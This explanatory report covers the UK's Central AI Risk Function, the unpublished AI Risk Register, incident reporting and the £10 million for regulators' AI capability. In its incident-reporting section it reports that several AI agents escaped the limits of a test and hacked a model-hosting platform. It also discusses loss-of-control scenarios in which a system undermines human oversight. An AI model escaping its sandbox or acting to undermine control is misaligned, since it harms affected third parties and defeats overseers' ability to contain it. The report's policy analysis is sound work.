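# The UK's Central AI Risk Function and the February 2024 response on AI regulation

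## What the government proposed in 2023 and announced in February 2024

The Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) is a team that the UK government set up in autumn 2023 to identify, assess and monitor the risks of artificial intelligence across the economy. It was first based in the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran AI policy from February 2023 until the government abolished the department in July 2026. On 6 February 2024 DSIT described the team's work in a policy paper (the February 2024 response) that answered a public consultation on AI regulation. In the paper, DSIT also offered regulators £10 million for AI skills and tools and asked key regulators to publish their approach to AI by 30 April. All of this followed from an earlier decision to regulate AI without an AI law or an AI regulator.

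### Existing regulators and five principles

In March 2023, the government proposed that existing regulators oversee AI in the fields they already knew. It did so in DSIT's *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2023), a white paper, which sets out a policy for comment before ministers carry it out. DSIT argued that the danger of an AI system depends on how it is used, so a chatbot that sorts customer queries for an online clothes shop needs lighter treatment than a similar one used in medical diagnosis. The medicines agency would regulate AI in medical devices, the Financial Conduct Authority would cover financial services, and the Information Commissioner's Office would cover personal data. DSIT thought a new regulator for every sector would add confusion and clash with the existing ones.

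To keep all these bodies roughly in line, DSIT gave them five principles to interpret within their own fields:

- **Safety, security and robustness:** AI systems should work reliably, and somebody should keep checking them for risks.
- **Transparency and explainability:** people should be able to learn when and how a system is in use and, to a degree that fits the risk, how it reaches its decisions.
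- **Fairness:** systems should not discriminate unfairly, undermine legal rights or produce unfair market outcomes.
- **Accountability and governance:** it should be clear who answers for a system at each stage, from design to use.
- **Contestability and redress:** people should be able to challenge a decision that harms them.

The principles were non-statutory. The government asked regulators to follow them as a matter of policy, but regulators had no legal duty to do so and could act on them only with powers they already held. The principles gave the public no new rights or routes to redress. DSIT kept them out of statute because it thought rigid rules could hold back innovation and slow the government's own response as the technology changed. It expected to add a legal duty on regulators later, unless the voluntary approach worked well enough.

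### Why a system with many regulators needs a centre

A single AI product can fall under several regulators. DSIT's white paper gave the example of a fictional recruitment company whose software shortlists job applicants. The Equality and Human Rights Commission would deal with any tendency of the software to favour some groups over others, the Information Commissioner's Office with the applicants' personal data, and the Employment Agency Standards Inspectorate with the conduct of recruitment agencies. The three bodies could give the company conflicting guidance, or none if each assumes another is handling it.

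There is also the regulatory gap, a risk that no regulator has the remit or powers to deal with. DSIT gave the example of self-driving cars. British road safety law works by licensing human drivers, which is of little use when software does the driving, and regulators could not solve that problem on their own.

Businesses had already complained to DSIT about a "patchwork" of rules with little central oversight. The consultation asked, among other things, about a new central government function to "coordinate, oversee, and evaluate" the framework, in the words of DSIT's *AI regulation* (2023). It ran for 12 weeks, to 21 June 2023, and drew 409 written responses, or 359 after officials removed duplicates, blanks and spam. Industry bodies, trade unions and business associations sent 132 of those, and regulators sent 23. Officials also spoke to 364 people at roundtables, workshops and meetings.

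The results appear in DSIT's February 2024 response, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation* (2024), which shares its main title with the white paper. Nearly all respondents agreed that the government should deliver the proposed functions centrally. Many (defined in the annex as a lot of people but not more than half) warned that without central functions there would be overlaps, gaps and poor coordination. When DSIT asked about applying the principles across different uses of AI, nearly half of respondents raised coordination between regulators or consistency across sectors.

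Respondents agreed on having a centre, but some wanted the central functions to have a basis in law or wanted an independent body to deliver them. Regulators at the roundtables liked the idea of a central point of contact but did not want it to intrude on their independence. DSIT kept the work inside government, at least at first, though it had conceded in the white paper that a more independent arrangement might have value in the longer term. This is awkward because DSIT gave its new risk team the job of evaluating how well interventions by government and regulators were working, so the team would be judging its own department's policy, among other things.

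### From seven functions to eight strands

In the white paper, DSIT listed seven central functions: monitoring and evaluating the framework, helping regulators apply the principles coherently, assessing risks across sectors, supporting innovators, educating businesses and the public, watching for new developments, and keeping the UK's approach compatible with those of other countries.

The proposed "central risk function" would rank risks as well as list them, because DSIT planned to tolerate some risk and intervene only where it mattered. It would cover unlikely but very grave risks, such as existential risks from artificial general intelligence. DSIT wanted it to learn from industries that record failures and near misses. It would also help smaller regulators that lacked technical staff, and propose how to close the gap when a serious risk fell outside every regulator's remit.

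In paragraph 19 of the February 2024 response, DSIT wrote that it had "already started to establish" the central function, and divided the work into eight strands, which were at very different stages.

| Strand | In place on 6 February 2024 | Just begun or still promised |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | A DSIT team with backgrounds in data science, engineering, economics and law | A consultation on a risk register during 2024; perhaps a risk management framework like that of the US standards agency NIST |
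| Regulator capabilities | Older schemes for staff secondments | £10 million, with the method of spending it still open |
| Regulator powers | Nothing yet | A review of gaps in regulators' powers and remits, with no end date |
| Coordination | Initial guidance to regulators on the five principles, out the same day | A steering committee of government and key regulators by spring 2024 |
| Research and innovation | Existing programmes such as Responsible AI UK | A commitment by the public research funder UKRI to improve links between regulators and its AI research; £19 million for 21 projects on trustworthy AI |
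| Ease of compliance | Eligibility criteria for an advice service, the AI and Digital Hub | The opening of the Hub, a pilot run by four regulators, in spring 2024 |
| Public trust | The AI Standards Hub (2022) and a collection of examples of AI assurance, meaning ways to check that a system is trustworthy (2023) | An introductory guide to AI assurance in spring 2024 |
| Monitoring and evaluation | Nothing yet | A plan, still in development, and a consultation on it in spring 2024 |

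Risk assessment was the only strand for which DSIT reported that a new team was already working. Much of what the middle column lists for the other strands was older than the response or came out on the same day. The last entry, monitoring and evaluation, is probably the weakest, because nearly a year after the white paper DSIT had not decided what it would measure. In the white paper, DSIT had placed this work "at the heart of our iterative approach", because the case for starting without legislation depended on noticing when the voluntary approach failed.

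The list had also changed since March 2023. Horizon scanning became an extension of the risk work. Compatibility with foreign rules moved out of the eight strands and into a separate chapter on international policy. Public education was reduced to work on standards, assurance and surveys of opinion. The white paper's plan for a regulatory "sandbox", in which several regulators would help companies bring AI products to market, became the AI and Digital Hub, which offers advice but no supervised test environment. Regulators' powers, which had been one item under another heading in the white paper, now had their own strand.

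### The central function, CAIRF and the AI Safety Institute

The *central function* is the whole set of activities in the table, not a single office. Officials used the term loosely, sometimes writing "functions". CAIRF is the team that carries out the risk assessment strand. In the written parliamentary answer *Artificial Intelligence*, Bhatti (2024) described CAIRF as "part of our central functions" and listed its tasks as assessing risks centrally, monitoring those on the government's AI Risk Register, and finding the right owner for each risk across government.

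The AI Safety Institute, which the government renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025, is separate from the Central AI Risk Function and has a different job. It tests the most advanced AI models before and after release and does safety research. Donelan (2023) told a Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that the prime minister had announced the Institute on 26 October 2023. It grew out of an existing taskforce on frontier AI. In the February 2024 response, DSIT said the Institute "is not a regulator" and that its tests would not certify any system as safe, because the available techniques might not be good enough to show that.

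CAIRF uses the Institute's findings, among other sources, but it covers much more than frontier models. A discriminatory hiring tool, for example, is a risk to the UK economy even when its model is several years old.

CAIRF existed by 19 September 2023, when ministers told Parliament that DSIT "has now established a central AI risk function", in the statement published as UK Parliament's *UK Artificial Intelligence Policy Update* (2023). DSIT's February 2024 response could be read as announcing it for the first time, because it described recruiting "a new multidisciplinary team". On 3 November 2023, Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, referred to DSIT's "recently established Central AI Risk Function" as separate from the new Institute. Ministers in the next government also dated its founding to autumn 2023, first Clark (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence*,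 a written answer that September, and then Vallance (2024) in *Artificial Intelligence*, in the Lords in December.

The February 2024 response describes what the central risk work would do almost word for word as the September statement did, with "the AI Safety Institute" in place of "the Taskforce". This is further evidence that DSIT was describing, and giving more work to, a team that had existed for about five months.

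Neither the name "Central AI Risk Function" nor its acronym, CAIRF, appears in the response. The closest phrase is "the central risk function", in a paragraph summarising what respondents wanted. Bhatti used the full name in Parliament 13 days later, so it was not left out to keep it secret.

According to the response, DSIT had around 20 people working on AI in February 2023 and over 160 by the end of that year, and it planned to have more than 270 in 2024. The last two figures combine the AI Policy Directorate, which makes policy, and the AI Safety Institute. This growth shows that the government was putting more weight on AI as a whole. DSIT gave no headcount for the risk team, so the figures don't show how many people were assessing risks across the economy.

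### Why the government put off legislation

The King's Speech of late 2023, which set out the government's planned bills for the parliamentary session, included no AI bill, as the chair of the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee pointed out to the Secretary of State, Michelle Donelan. The government was waiting mainly because it did not know enough. DSIT admitted in the February 2024 response that "we do not fully understand what the most powerful systems are capable of". Binding rules written too early could miss the real risks, go out of date or stifle innovation. DSIT (2024) also told MPs in a letter that AI would eventually need legislation, once understanding of the risks had matured.

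DSIT set several conditions for legislating. Existing safeguards would have to be inadequate, and existing legal powers too weak to make up for them. Ministers would have to doubt that all the relevant companies would carry out their voluntary commitments, and be confident that a new law would cut risk significantly without unduly dampening innovation and competition. That last condition is hard to meet because most of the evidence about how a rule affects innovation becomes available only after the rule is in force.

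Yet in the same document DSIT argued that its approach had a serious weakness. It gave the hypothetical example of an accountancy firm that buys a hiring tool from a UK supplier. The supplier built the tool on an overseas developer's foundation model, a large model that other companies adapt to many tasks. The model learned from biased employment records, and the tool discriminates. The accountancy firm will usually be liable under equality law, though it did not help build the model and can do little to fix it. A flaw in a foundation model can also affect many sectors at once, and no single regulator's remit neatly covers the model.

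In February 2024 DSIT set out an early case for binding rules on the few companies that develop the most capable general-purpose models. It suggested identifying them by the computing power they use in training combined with the results of capability tests, though half of respondents had called computing power an inadequate measure. The duties might cover openness about training data, risk management and corporate governance. Less than a year earlier, in March 2023, DSIT had called specific action on foundation models "premature". It promised an update on the new ideas by the end of 2024 but set no date for a bill.

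## How the Central AI Risk Function and its risk register work

The government had put off legislation, so it was relying on officials to notice AI risks early and find somebody with existing powers to deal with them. That job fell to CAIRF, whose main tool is the AI Risk Register. The government appears never to have published the register or a manual for it. Outsiders know about the method mostly from the February 2024 response, a letter to a Lords committee and a few short written answers to MPs and peers.

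### From a risk to a risk owner

The fullest account of the Central AI Risk Function (CAIRF) is in Donelan's (2024) letter of April 2024, which replied to a report on large language models by the Lords Communications and Digital Committee. Donelan described CAIRF as giving "a single Government view of the risks posed by AI".

CAIRF first identifies risks, drawing on people in government, industry and academia and on the AI Safety Institute. DSIT sorted AI risks into misuse by criminals and others, societal harms such as discrimination, and autonomy risks, in which AI systems act without proper human control. CAIRF is meant to cover all three and, according to Donelan, to look at weaknesses in society as well as in the technology.

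Next, CAIRF assesses the risk. Two days after the February 2024 response came out, an MP asked what criteria DSIT used for putting a risk on the register. Bhatti answered that CAIRF would look at model capabilities, adoption, release practices, use cases, actors and "other vulnerabilities". It would also consider how far existing safeguards reduce the risk and where gaps remain.

This describes what officials consider, but Bhatti gave no level of likelihood or harm at which a risk goes on the register, and no way of weighing one factor against another. An outsider therefore can't tell whether CAIRF left a risk off because it was minor or because nobody had thought of it. The definition of a catastrophic risk is just as loose. The Lords committee had used figures of more than 1,000 deaths in the UK and tens of billions in financial damage, but Donelan's reply referred only to "widespread and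 extreme impacts".

The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit* (2026) sets out a more exact method, but it is meant to help public bodies manage the risks of their own AI projects. A project team scores each risk from 1 (a chance below 5%) to 5 (a chance above 80%) for likelihood, and from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic) for impact. It then multiplies the two scores and compares the risk's severity and likelihood with what its department is willing to accept.

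Ministers have not said whether CAIRF scores risks this way. If it does, the method will work badly at the extremes. A catastrophe scores 5 (1 × 5) whether its chance of happening is 4% or one in a million. An almost certain nuisance also scores 5 (5 × 1). This may matter little to a department choosing a chatbot, but it matters for a register that covers both everyday bias and national disasters.

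Once a risk is on the register, CAIRF looks for its owner, the department, agency or regulator responsible for dealing with it. For example, Donelan listed election security, child sexual abuse, fraud and terrorism as Home Office responsibilities. As Bhatti told Parliament, DSIT kept the measures that cut across many risks, but in many cases it was not the risk owner.

Another MP asked whether DSIT had set a deadline for acting once a risk was on the register. Bhatti replied that the right plan "depends on the nature of the risk itself". A new type of fraud and a slow change in the job market do need different timetables, but DSIT could still have set a deadline for naming an owner or writing a plan, and Bhatti mentioned neither. Ministers also did not describe any power for CAIRF to make an owner act. Donelan wrote that the team's mix of skills helped it "advocate effectively across Government",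 which suggests it works mainly by persuasion.

The last step is monitoring, which includes judging whether existing measures are reducing the risks on the register. The register should also help officials spot regulatory gaps and decide what to fix first. A separate review of regulators' powers was supposed to cover the legal issues.

### An illustration: a biased recruitment tool

The case below is invented, though DSIT did name recruitment and credit applications as areas where biased AI could lead to discrimination.

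Suppose two employers use the same software to rank job applicants. The software marks people down for career breaks, so it rejects many women who took time off to raise children. One applicant complains to the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) that the first employer won't explain how it used her data. Another tells the Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) that the second employer rejected her because of her sex. The ICO checks whether the first employer handled personal data fairly and openly, while the EHRC considers whether the second broke equality law. Both regulators could do their jobs well without learning that the two complaints involve the same software.

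CAIRF would start from the software. Applied to this case, Bhatti's factors might lead to questions like these:

| Factor | What CAIRF would need to find out |
|---|---|
| Model capabilities | Can the software predict who will do a job well, or does it mostly copy past hiring decisions? |
| Adoption | How many employers use it, and how many applicants do they screen with it? |
| Release practices | Does the developer run the model itself, so that one fix reaches everyone, or do customers hold their own copies? |
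| Use cases | Do employers use it only for shortlisting, or also for promotion and dismissal? |
| Actors | Who built the model, who adapted it, and who makes the final decision? |
| Existing mitigations | Do equality law, data protection law and checks by human staff catch the problem in practice? |

The answers might show that the two employers bought from different suppliers that had built their products on the same model. The bias would then have a single cause and could affect hundreds of other employers. It might also affect a bank that uses the model to assess loan applicants, and neither regulator would learn this from a complaint about a job.

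Like the accountancy firm in DSIT's example, the employers would be held responsible for a flaw they couldn't fix. Donelan reported early findings that existing law can make it "hard to hold AI developers to account" for some of these risks. Choosing a risk owner would therefore be difficult. The ICO and the EHRC would each be responsible for part of the problem, and DSIT would probably have had to deal with the model itself.

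All this assumes that CAIRF hears about the two complaints, and ministers have described no system that would routinely send them there.

### The missing incident reports

*AI incident reporting* (2024), written by Shaffer Shane for the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, mainly argued that DSIT had no central, up-to-date picture of how AI was going wrong in use. News outlets had recorded over 10,000 AI safety incidents since 2014. Authorities collect and investigate safety incidents in aviation and medicine, but the UK had no effective equivalent for AI. Shane accepted that some regulators would receive some reports, but probably not about the new kinds of harm from the most advanced models.

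Shaffer Shane thought the government could use incident reports to check whether regulation was working and to respond quickly to major incidents. The reports would also give CAIRF and the AI Safety Institute early warnings for their risk assessments. He was especially worried about failures in the government's own AI, such as a system that wrongly stops someone's benefits, and about harm from AI companions and therapists. He recommended starting with a reporting system for the public sector, which he called "low-hanging fruit". He said DSIT should then ask regulators and experts where the worst gaps were and build its own capacity to investigate, perhaps with a pilot database.

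The argument is strong for risks like the recruitment tool, where the pattern shows up only when someone puts many small cases together. It is weaker for disasters that have never happened, because there are no reports of them to collect, though reports of near misses could still help. The 10,000 figure is only a rough guide because it depends on what journalists choose to cover, but that reliance on journalists was part of Shaffer Shane's complaint.

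The government doesn't seem to have answered his paper directly, but ministers have faced similar questions since. In March 2026 an MP asked how the AI Security Institute, as it was by then called, receives systematic information about AI incidents in critical national infrastructure. Narayan (2026), then a junior minister at DSIT, replied that the Institute worked closely with AI developers and had found many weaknesses that they fixed before release, but he named no reporting system. Testing a model before release is useful, but officials can't learn from it what happens later in a power station or a hospital.

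RAND, a research organisation the government had hired to study loss-of-control emergencies, recommended in July 2025 that governments consider mandatory reporting, according to a House of Lords Library briefing. That September, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published a second report, on how ready the UK was for AI security incidents. Whittaker summarised it for a law firm in *Preparing for AI Emergencies*.

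In the September 2026 toolkit, the Government Digital Service (GDS), which runs shared digital services for government, encourages departments to keep a central log of AI risks and share it with GDS and CAIRF. This is the nearest thing to progress. It would help CAIRF decide which risks to study first, and it resembles Shaffer Shane's idea of starting with the public sector. But sharing is optional, and the toolkit defines a risk as "a potential future event", so a department could share its whole log without reporting any failure that had already happened.

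The question became more urgent in July 2026, when several OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and data. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, wrote to Narayan, by then the minister for AI and attending Cabinet. In the committee's letter, *AI safety and ARIA governance* (2026), she asked what reporting requirements applied to such incidents and whether he thought they were adequate. She wanted an answer by 18 September and intended to publish it, but no public reply is known.

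### The promise to publish

In February 2024 DSIT said that the register would be a "single source of truth" on AI risks for regulators, departments and "external groups". Including external groups implied that DSIT would publish at least some of the register. DSIT soon confirmed this in a written answer to an MP who had asked how many risks were on it. DSIT gave no number, but said that it had committed in the white paper to publishing the register and that this would "commence from Spring 2024". The website Parallel Parliament (2024) republished the answer.

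DSIT had also promised a targeted consultation during 2024 to check that the register covered the full range of risks. It planned to involve regulators, academics, civil society and industry. By April, Donelan was describing the plan as a spring consultation on CAIRF's "risk framework".

Spring passed, and a general election in July brought in a Labour government. In September an MP asked whether it planned to introduce an AI risk register. Clark answered that one already existed, but did not mention publishing it. In December a peer asked almost the same question. Vallance replied that the register dated from 2023 and that the government was "considering how best to engage the wider public" on AI risks, but he gave no publication date. The register seems not to have been well known, since members of both Houses were asking whether the government would create one about a year after it had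 done so.

There is no public sign that the consultation took place. DSIT could have held it privately, since a targeted consultation goes only to chosen organisations, but it doesn't seem to have released any questions or results. No part of the register appears to have come out by late 2026 either.

DSIT itself made a good case for openness. It wanted the consultation because outsiders might notice risks that officials had missed, and it expected people outside government to use the result. GDS warns in the 2026 toolkit that fear of unknown risks can put organisations off adopting AI, so a public list of known risks and safeguards might also help a government that wants more people to use the technology.

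Ministers gave no reason in these answers for withholding the register. The most likely reason is security. Donelan said CAIRF was working with the Cabinet Office to keep the register consistent with the National Security Risk Assessment, which is classified. An entry on AI and biological weapons would help an attacker if it set out the gaps in Britain's defences.

That is a good reason to withhold some entries, but it hardly applies to biased recruitment software. The government already handles this problem for other risks with a two-part system, which Narayan (2025) described in *Department for Science, Innovation and Technology*. It keeps the National Security Risk Assessment secret and publishes a National Risk Register. CAIRF could do the same with AI, and ministers haven't explained why it doesn't.

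### What is on the register

Ministers have described the register's contents only in broad terms. It lists individual risks to national security, defence, the economy and society, including misuse and bias. The most specific detail came in February 2026, when an MP asked whether the next National Risk Register would include scenarios in which people lose control of an AI system. Jarvis (2026), a Cabinet Office minister, made no commitment on that, but said the AI Risk Register already included such scenarios.

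His answer also helps distinguish three documents with similar names. The National Risk Register covers all kinds of emergencies, with scenarios to help people prepare for them. Its 2025 edition mentions AI as a chronic risk, meaning a long-running challenge rather than a sudden event. The Chronic Risks Analysis looks at these medium- and long-term challenges together, including AI. The AI Risk Register, which the public can't read, deals only with AI but is meant to cover every kind of AI risk, making it the most detailed of the three on the subject.

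It's also unclear what the government counts as loss of control. The House of Lords Library briefing describes a passive form, in which people stop supervising systems properly because they trust them too much or can't keep up with them. In the active form, a system acts to undermine human control. The two forms call for different safeguards and perhaps different risk owners. RAND had advised governments to agree on a clear, shared definition with developers. When an MP asked in early 2026 how DSIT defined loss of control, and whether other departments used the same definition, Narayan described the AI Security Institute's research and gave no definition. Officials may have an unpublished definition, but if they don't, departments could interpret the same register entry differently and prepare for different emergencies.

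### After the abolition of DSIT

CAIRF continued after the change of government in 2024. In January 2025 the new ministers told the Commons committee that CAIRF worked with the AI Safety Institute and helped departments reduce AI risks, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. CAIRF's status after DSIT's abolition is harder to establish.

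The government announced the break-up of DSIT on 22 July 2026. According to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*, the Cabinet Office takes over AI strategy, the use of AI in the public sector and the AI Security Institute. A new AI Taskforce, based in an office that serves the prime minister and Cabinet, leads overall strategy. GDS went to the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport, and other work went to the renamed Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. The fact sheet does not mention CAIRF.

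The UK Government's *AI Risk Management Toolkit*, published on 8 September, almost seven weeks after the announcement, refers to "DSIT's CAIRF team" in the present tense. It describes the team as preparing common risk scenarios and mapping their causes, so that departments can deal with a cause as well as its effects. This is weak evidence that CAIRF was still at work, because the wording is old. A GDS draft from before the abolition had the same sentence about sharing risk logs with CAIRF, and the toolkit's web page still gave a DSIT email address.

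The guidance misnames the team as the "Central AI Risk Toolkit Team (CAIRF)". It also calls the Cyber Assessment Framework the "Cyber Assessment toolkit (CAF)", so somebody probably replaced "framework" with "toolkit" throughout. The guidance is poor evidence of where the team sits, because nobody had checked that it got the team's name right.

No public document seems to show which department CAIRF is now in. The Cabinet Office is the most likely, because it took over AI strategy and the AI Security Institute and already works on national risk assessment. But Narayan's post as minister for AI covers both the Cabinet Office and the business department, so the team could have gone to either, or ministers could have split it between them.

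The Institute for Government, a think tank, warned that breaking up DSIT would create more uncertainty and a loss of focus. DSIT was responsible for measures that cut across many AI risks, and its abolition left every risk it owned on the register in need of a new owner. CAIRF, if it still exists, is responsible for finding those owners.

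## The £10 million for regulators' AI capability

Assigning an AI risk to a regulator achieves little if nobody there understands the technology. In February 2024 DSIT acknowledged that some regulators had the right people for AI and that others were "less prepared". It offered £10 million to "jumpstart" regulators' AI capability. Parliamentary committees criticised the size of the sum and the slow pace of support, and there seems to be no public account of how the government spent the money.

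### What the money was for

DSIT used "capability" to mean "skills, tools, and expertise". It wanted regulators to build practical tools for dealing with AI, alone or together, and to do research that would shape their approach for years. DSIT gave no examples, but a program for finding bias in recruitment software would fit. The EHRC could use it in a discrimination case and the ICO in a data protection case. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) might adapt it to check loan decisions, and sharing the tool would save each regulator from having to pay for its own.

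Regulators need capacity, meaning enough staff and money to do the work, as well as capability. A regulator with a good testing tool still needs people to run it, investigate the company and defend the findings in court. The £10 million was mainly for tools and research, and a temporary grant would in any case be a poor way to pay permanent staff. DSIT treated recruitment as a separate problem and said it would explore more flexible pay and conditions for specialists.

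The £10 million was also a small part of a much larger headline figure. The ministerial statement of 6 February, republished by Parallel Parliament (2024), included it in "over £100 million to support AI innovation and regulation". Most of that was for research:

| Spending announced | Amount |
|---|---|
| Nine AI research hubs, in fields from mathematics to healthcare | £80 million |
| Regulators' AI capability | £10 million |
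| A partnership with the United States on responsible AI | £9 million |
| Arts and humanities research on responsible AI in areas such as policing and education | £2 million |

These sums add up to £101 million, which is probably how DSIT arrived at its headline figure, though it didn't show the calculation. It announced other AI research funding in the same document.

Regulators were getting about a tenth of the total funding. In the trade press, Computing's *Government pledges more than £100m of AI funding* called the breakdown a cause for concern because about £90 million was going to research hubs. PublicTechnology's *Ministers commit £10m to boost regulators' AI expertise* reported that the £90 million also covered the American partnership.

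### The dispute over pace and size

The Lords Communications and Digital Committee published its report on large language models on 2 February 2024, four days before DSIT announced the money, so its criticism was about the delay rather than the amount. Tarran (2024) compared the two documents in *£10m for UK regulators to 'jumpstart' AI capabilities*. The committee said the government was "too slow" to give regulators the tools they needed. In March 2023, DSIT had proposed central teams to support regulators, but the committee heard in November that regulators "did not appear to know what was happening" with them. It wanted the government to fund those teams faster and to give some regulators powers to investigate and impose penalties.

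Donelan appeared before the committee on the day of the announcement and promised to "stay on top" of what regulators needed. In her written reply that April, she conceded that the £10 million would not "fix all". She said it added to other work, including the plan for flexible pay, which the government's chief scientific adviser, Angela McLean, had recommended. She attributed the delay to DSIT building the central function in stages, starting with risk assessment. That order was reasonable, since officials need to know the risks before they can decide which regulators need help, but it meant that regulators were still waiting for much of the support the Lords had asked for.

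In May 2024, the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee called the £10 million "clearly insufficient to meet the challenge" in *Governance of artificial intelligence (AI)* (2024). The committee considered an equal split among the 14 regulators that the government had asked to publish their approach to AI. Each would get about £714,000, or roughly 0.0085% of Microsoft's UK turnover in the year to June 2023.

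This figure is striking, but it is a weak argument because Microsoft earns much of its money from products other than AI, and regulators had their own budgets as well as the grant. A company's turnover is also a poor guide to what it costs to regulate the company. The comparison matters more when a regulator competes with a technology firm for specialists or faces its lawyers in a long case. DSIT planned to spread the money over two years, so an equal share for each regulator would have been about £357,000 a year. That would pay for four specialists if each cost about £90,000 a year, including pensions and overheads.

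The committee's better evidence came from regulators themselves. Melanie Dawes, chief executive of the communications regulator Ofcom, told MPs that the Treasury had for many years held its budget to a "flat cash" cap, which did not rise with inflation. She said Ofcom had coped by becoming more efficient but would need new resources if the government asked it to do more on AI. It was already taking on a large new role under the Online Safety Act 2023. The Committee on Standards in Public Life, which advises the government on ethics, also reported that tight finances limited how fast and how widely some regulators could respond to AI.

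Some regulators said they were short of money, but Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority all told the committee they were well placed to deal with AI in their fields. These four are among the regulators with the most experience of digital technology, so their confidence is weak evidence that the others are prepared.

MPs wanted the next government to agree a larger sum with regulators and to consider a levy on industry. A levy would help some regulators more than others. The FCA already gets all its money from the firms it regulates. Ofcom also charges companies, but the Treasury caps its spending, so a levy would do little for it unless the Treasury raised the cap too. The EHRC would have more to gain because it has no industry of its own to charge.

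DSIT's immediate response was that it was improving regulators' skills as part of a £100 million package, according to LBC's *AI regulators in UK are 'under-resourced', warns science committee chairman* (2024). This did not answer the committee, which had criticised the £10 million for regulators, not the money for research hubs.

The new Labour government gave a fuller reply in January 2025. Whittaker, in *Governance of AI*, quoted its commitment to give regulators "the right expertise and resources" and reported that it would fund their AI capabilities. SCL described support through the Regulatory Innovation Office (RIO), which the government had set up in October 2024 to remove regulatory obstacles to new technology. Neither source reported a new sum or an answer on the levy.

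### The fund that did not open in summer 2024

In spring 2024 an MP asked how much of the £10 million the government had allocated. DSIT gave no amount and said it was still designing "the mechanism for allocating the £10m", according to the answer republished by Parallel Parliament. It expected to launch a fund that summer and allocate the money during the 2024–25 and 2025–26 financial years, that is, by the end of March 2026.

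The general election on 4 July came just as the fund was supposed to open. There is no public sign that it opened that summer or that the new government cancelled it. In April 2025, after the first of the two years had ended, a peer asked Vallance for reassurance about regulators' capabilities. Vallance cited the RIO and said "a number of actions" were under way (Parallel Parliament, *AI*, 2025).

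On 3 September 2025, about 19 months after DSIT promised the £10 million, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced £2.7 million for named projects to build regulators' AI capability in a speech at Mansion House in London. The UK government's *Investment in British AI companies hits record levels* named three recipients: the energy regulator Ofgem, the Civil Aviation Authority and the Office for Nuclear Regulation. Hersey (2025), in *AI project funding for raft of UK regulators aims to lower hurdles*, added the privacy regulator, the ICO.

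The next day the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF, 2025), which brings together Ofcom, the ICO, the FCA and the Competition and Markets Authority, announced that it had received £800,000 from the RIO's AI Capability Fund. It is using the money to develop a prototype digital library where businesses can find all four regulators' rules in one place. Kyle had announced this grant in the same speech, so it was probably part of the £2.7 million.

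By 21 October the total had grown. The Regulatory Innovation Office (2025) put the AI Capability Fund at up to £3.6 million and listed these projects:

| Recipient | Project | Role of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Ofgem | A tool to speed up the delivery of up to £30 billion for infrastructure projects | The regulator's own tool |
| Civil Aviation Authority | Analysis of air accident reports; assistants and simulators to help with drone approvals | The regulator's own tool |
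| Office for Nuclear Regulation | A supervised trial of AI in nuclear installations | Something to regulate |
| ICO | Groundwork for real-world tests of AI data protection technologies | Something to regulate |
| Centre for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles | Research on rules for driverless vehicles in airports, ports and factories | Something to regulate |
| DRCF | The digital library | Mainly a subject of the rules that businesses look up |

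The RIO also described AI projects at the medicines regulator, where staff would use AI to help assess clinical trials and licence applications, and at the Care Quality Commission, which would try out voice technology during inspections. It probably paid for these from the same fund, which might explain the £900,000 difference between the September and October totals. But it introduced them alongside projects from an older scheme, the Regulators' Pioneer Fund, and didn't give the cost of each.

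### Whether this was the same money

The £10 million could have become the AI Capability Fund. Both were for regulators' AI capability, and both came from DSIT, where the RIO was based. The awards also fell within the two years that DSIT had set aside for spending the £10 million. A fund due to open in summer 2024 could easily have opened a year late after an election and a change of government.

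However, when the RIO described the awards, it called the fund "new" and did not connect it with the £10 million. This wording does not rule out a connection, because a new government often has political reasons to present inherited money as its own, but it leaves outsiders unable to confirm one.

No public source seems to settle whether the AI Capability Fund was the successor to the £10 million, or to show how much of that money the government spent. If it was the successor, and the RIO paid out all £3.6 million, that accounts for 36% of the original promise. The other £6.4 million might have gone to projects not labelled as part of it, or the government might never have spent it. If the fund was separate, there is no clear record of any spending from the £10 million.

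The Regulators' Pioneer Fund doesn't fill this gap, because it is not a programme for improving regulators' knowledge of AI. It supports local councils as well as regulators, and the RIO awarded about £8.9 million in the fund's fourth round in October 2025. Some of that year's projects used AI, but they ranged from drone deliveries in rural Scotland to a faster way of buying a house.

DSIT could answer the question by stating what it spent in each of the two years. Instead, ministers began to attribute the commitment to a later document. In February 2026 Narayan told Parliament that the government had promised to work with regulators on their capabilities in response to the AI Opportunities Action Plan, a set of 50 proposals from January 2025 for making Britain a leading AI country. DSIT had made a similar promise, with £10 million of funding, almost a year before that plan came out.

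### From addressing risks to speeding up approvals

The purpose of the money had also changed. In February 2024, DSIT wanted regulators to develop tools "to address AI risks and opportunities". In September 2025, the government said better AI capability would help regulators "streamline the regulatory environment" and bring new technologies to market faster. A month later, the RIO described the fund as a way to help regulators use AI to speed up approvals and reduce the burden on business.

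Using AI and regulating it take different skills. Ofgem may learn a good deal about AI by building a tool to process infrastructure funding, but that won't necessarily help it judge whether an energy company's own AI is safe. The DRCF library is a shared tool, as DSIT wanted in 2024, but it helps companies find the rules, whereas a shared bias test would help regulators check whether companies are breaking them.

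The change was only partial. The nuclear project lets a regulator study AI in a setting where mistakes could be very serious, and the ICO's project aims to protect consumers while developers test new products. Using AI to analyse accident reports could make flying safer, even though the regulator is the one using it. According to Electronic Specifier's *£2.7m government fund to support streamlining AI*, Kyle also denied that faster approval meant lower safety standards and called the policy "smart regulation". Quicker decisions can be just as careful if AI takes over routine paperwork and leaves experts more time for difficult cases.

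Still, the government's measures of success had changed. The RIO said the AI projects would test whether the technology could raise regulators' "productivity and impact", with economic growth among the aims. It did not set a target for finding more harmful AI systems or investigating them sooner. Narayan later told Parliament that the technology secretary had written to 19 regulators in January 2026, asking them to work with DSIT on plans to enable AI innovation.

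## The request that regulators publish their approach to AI

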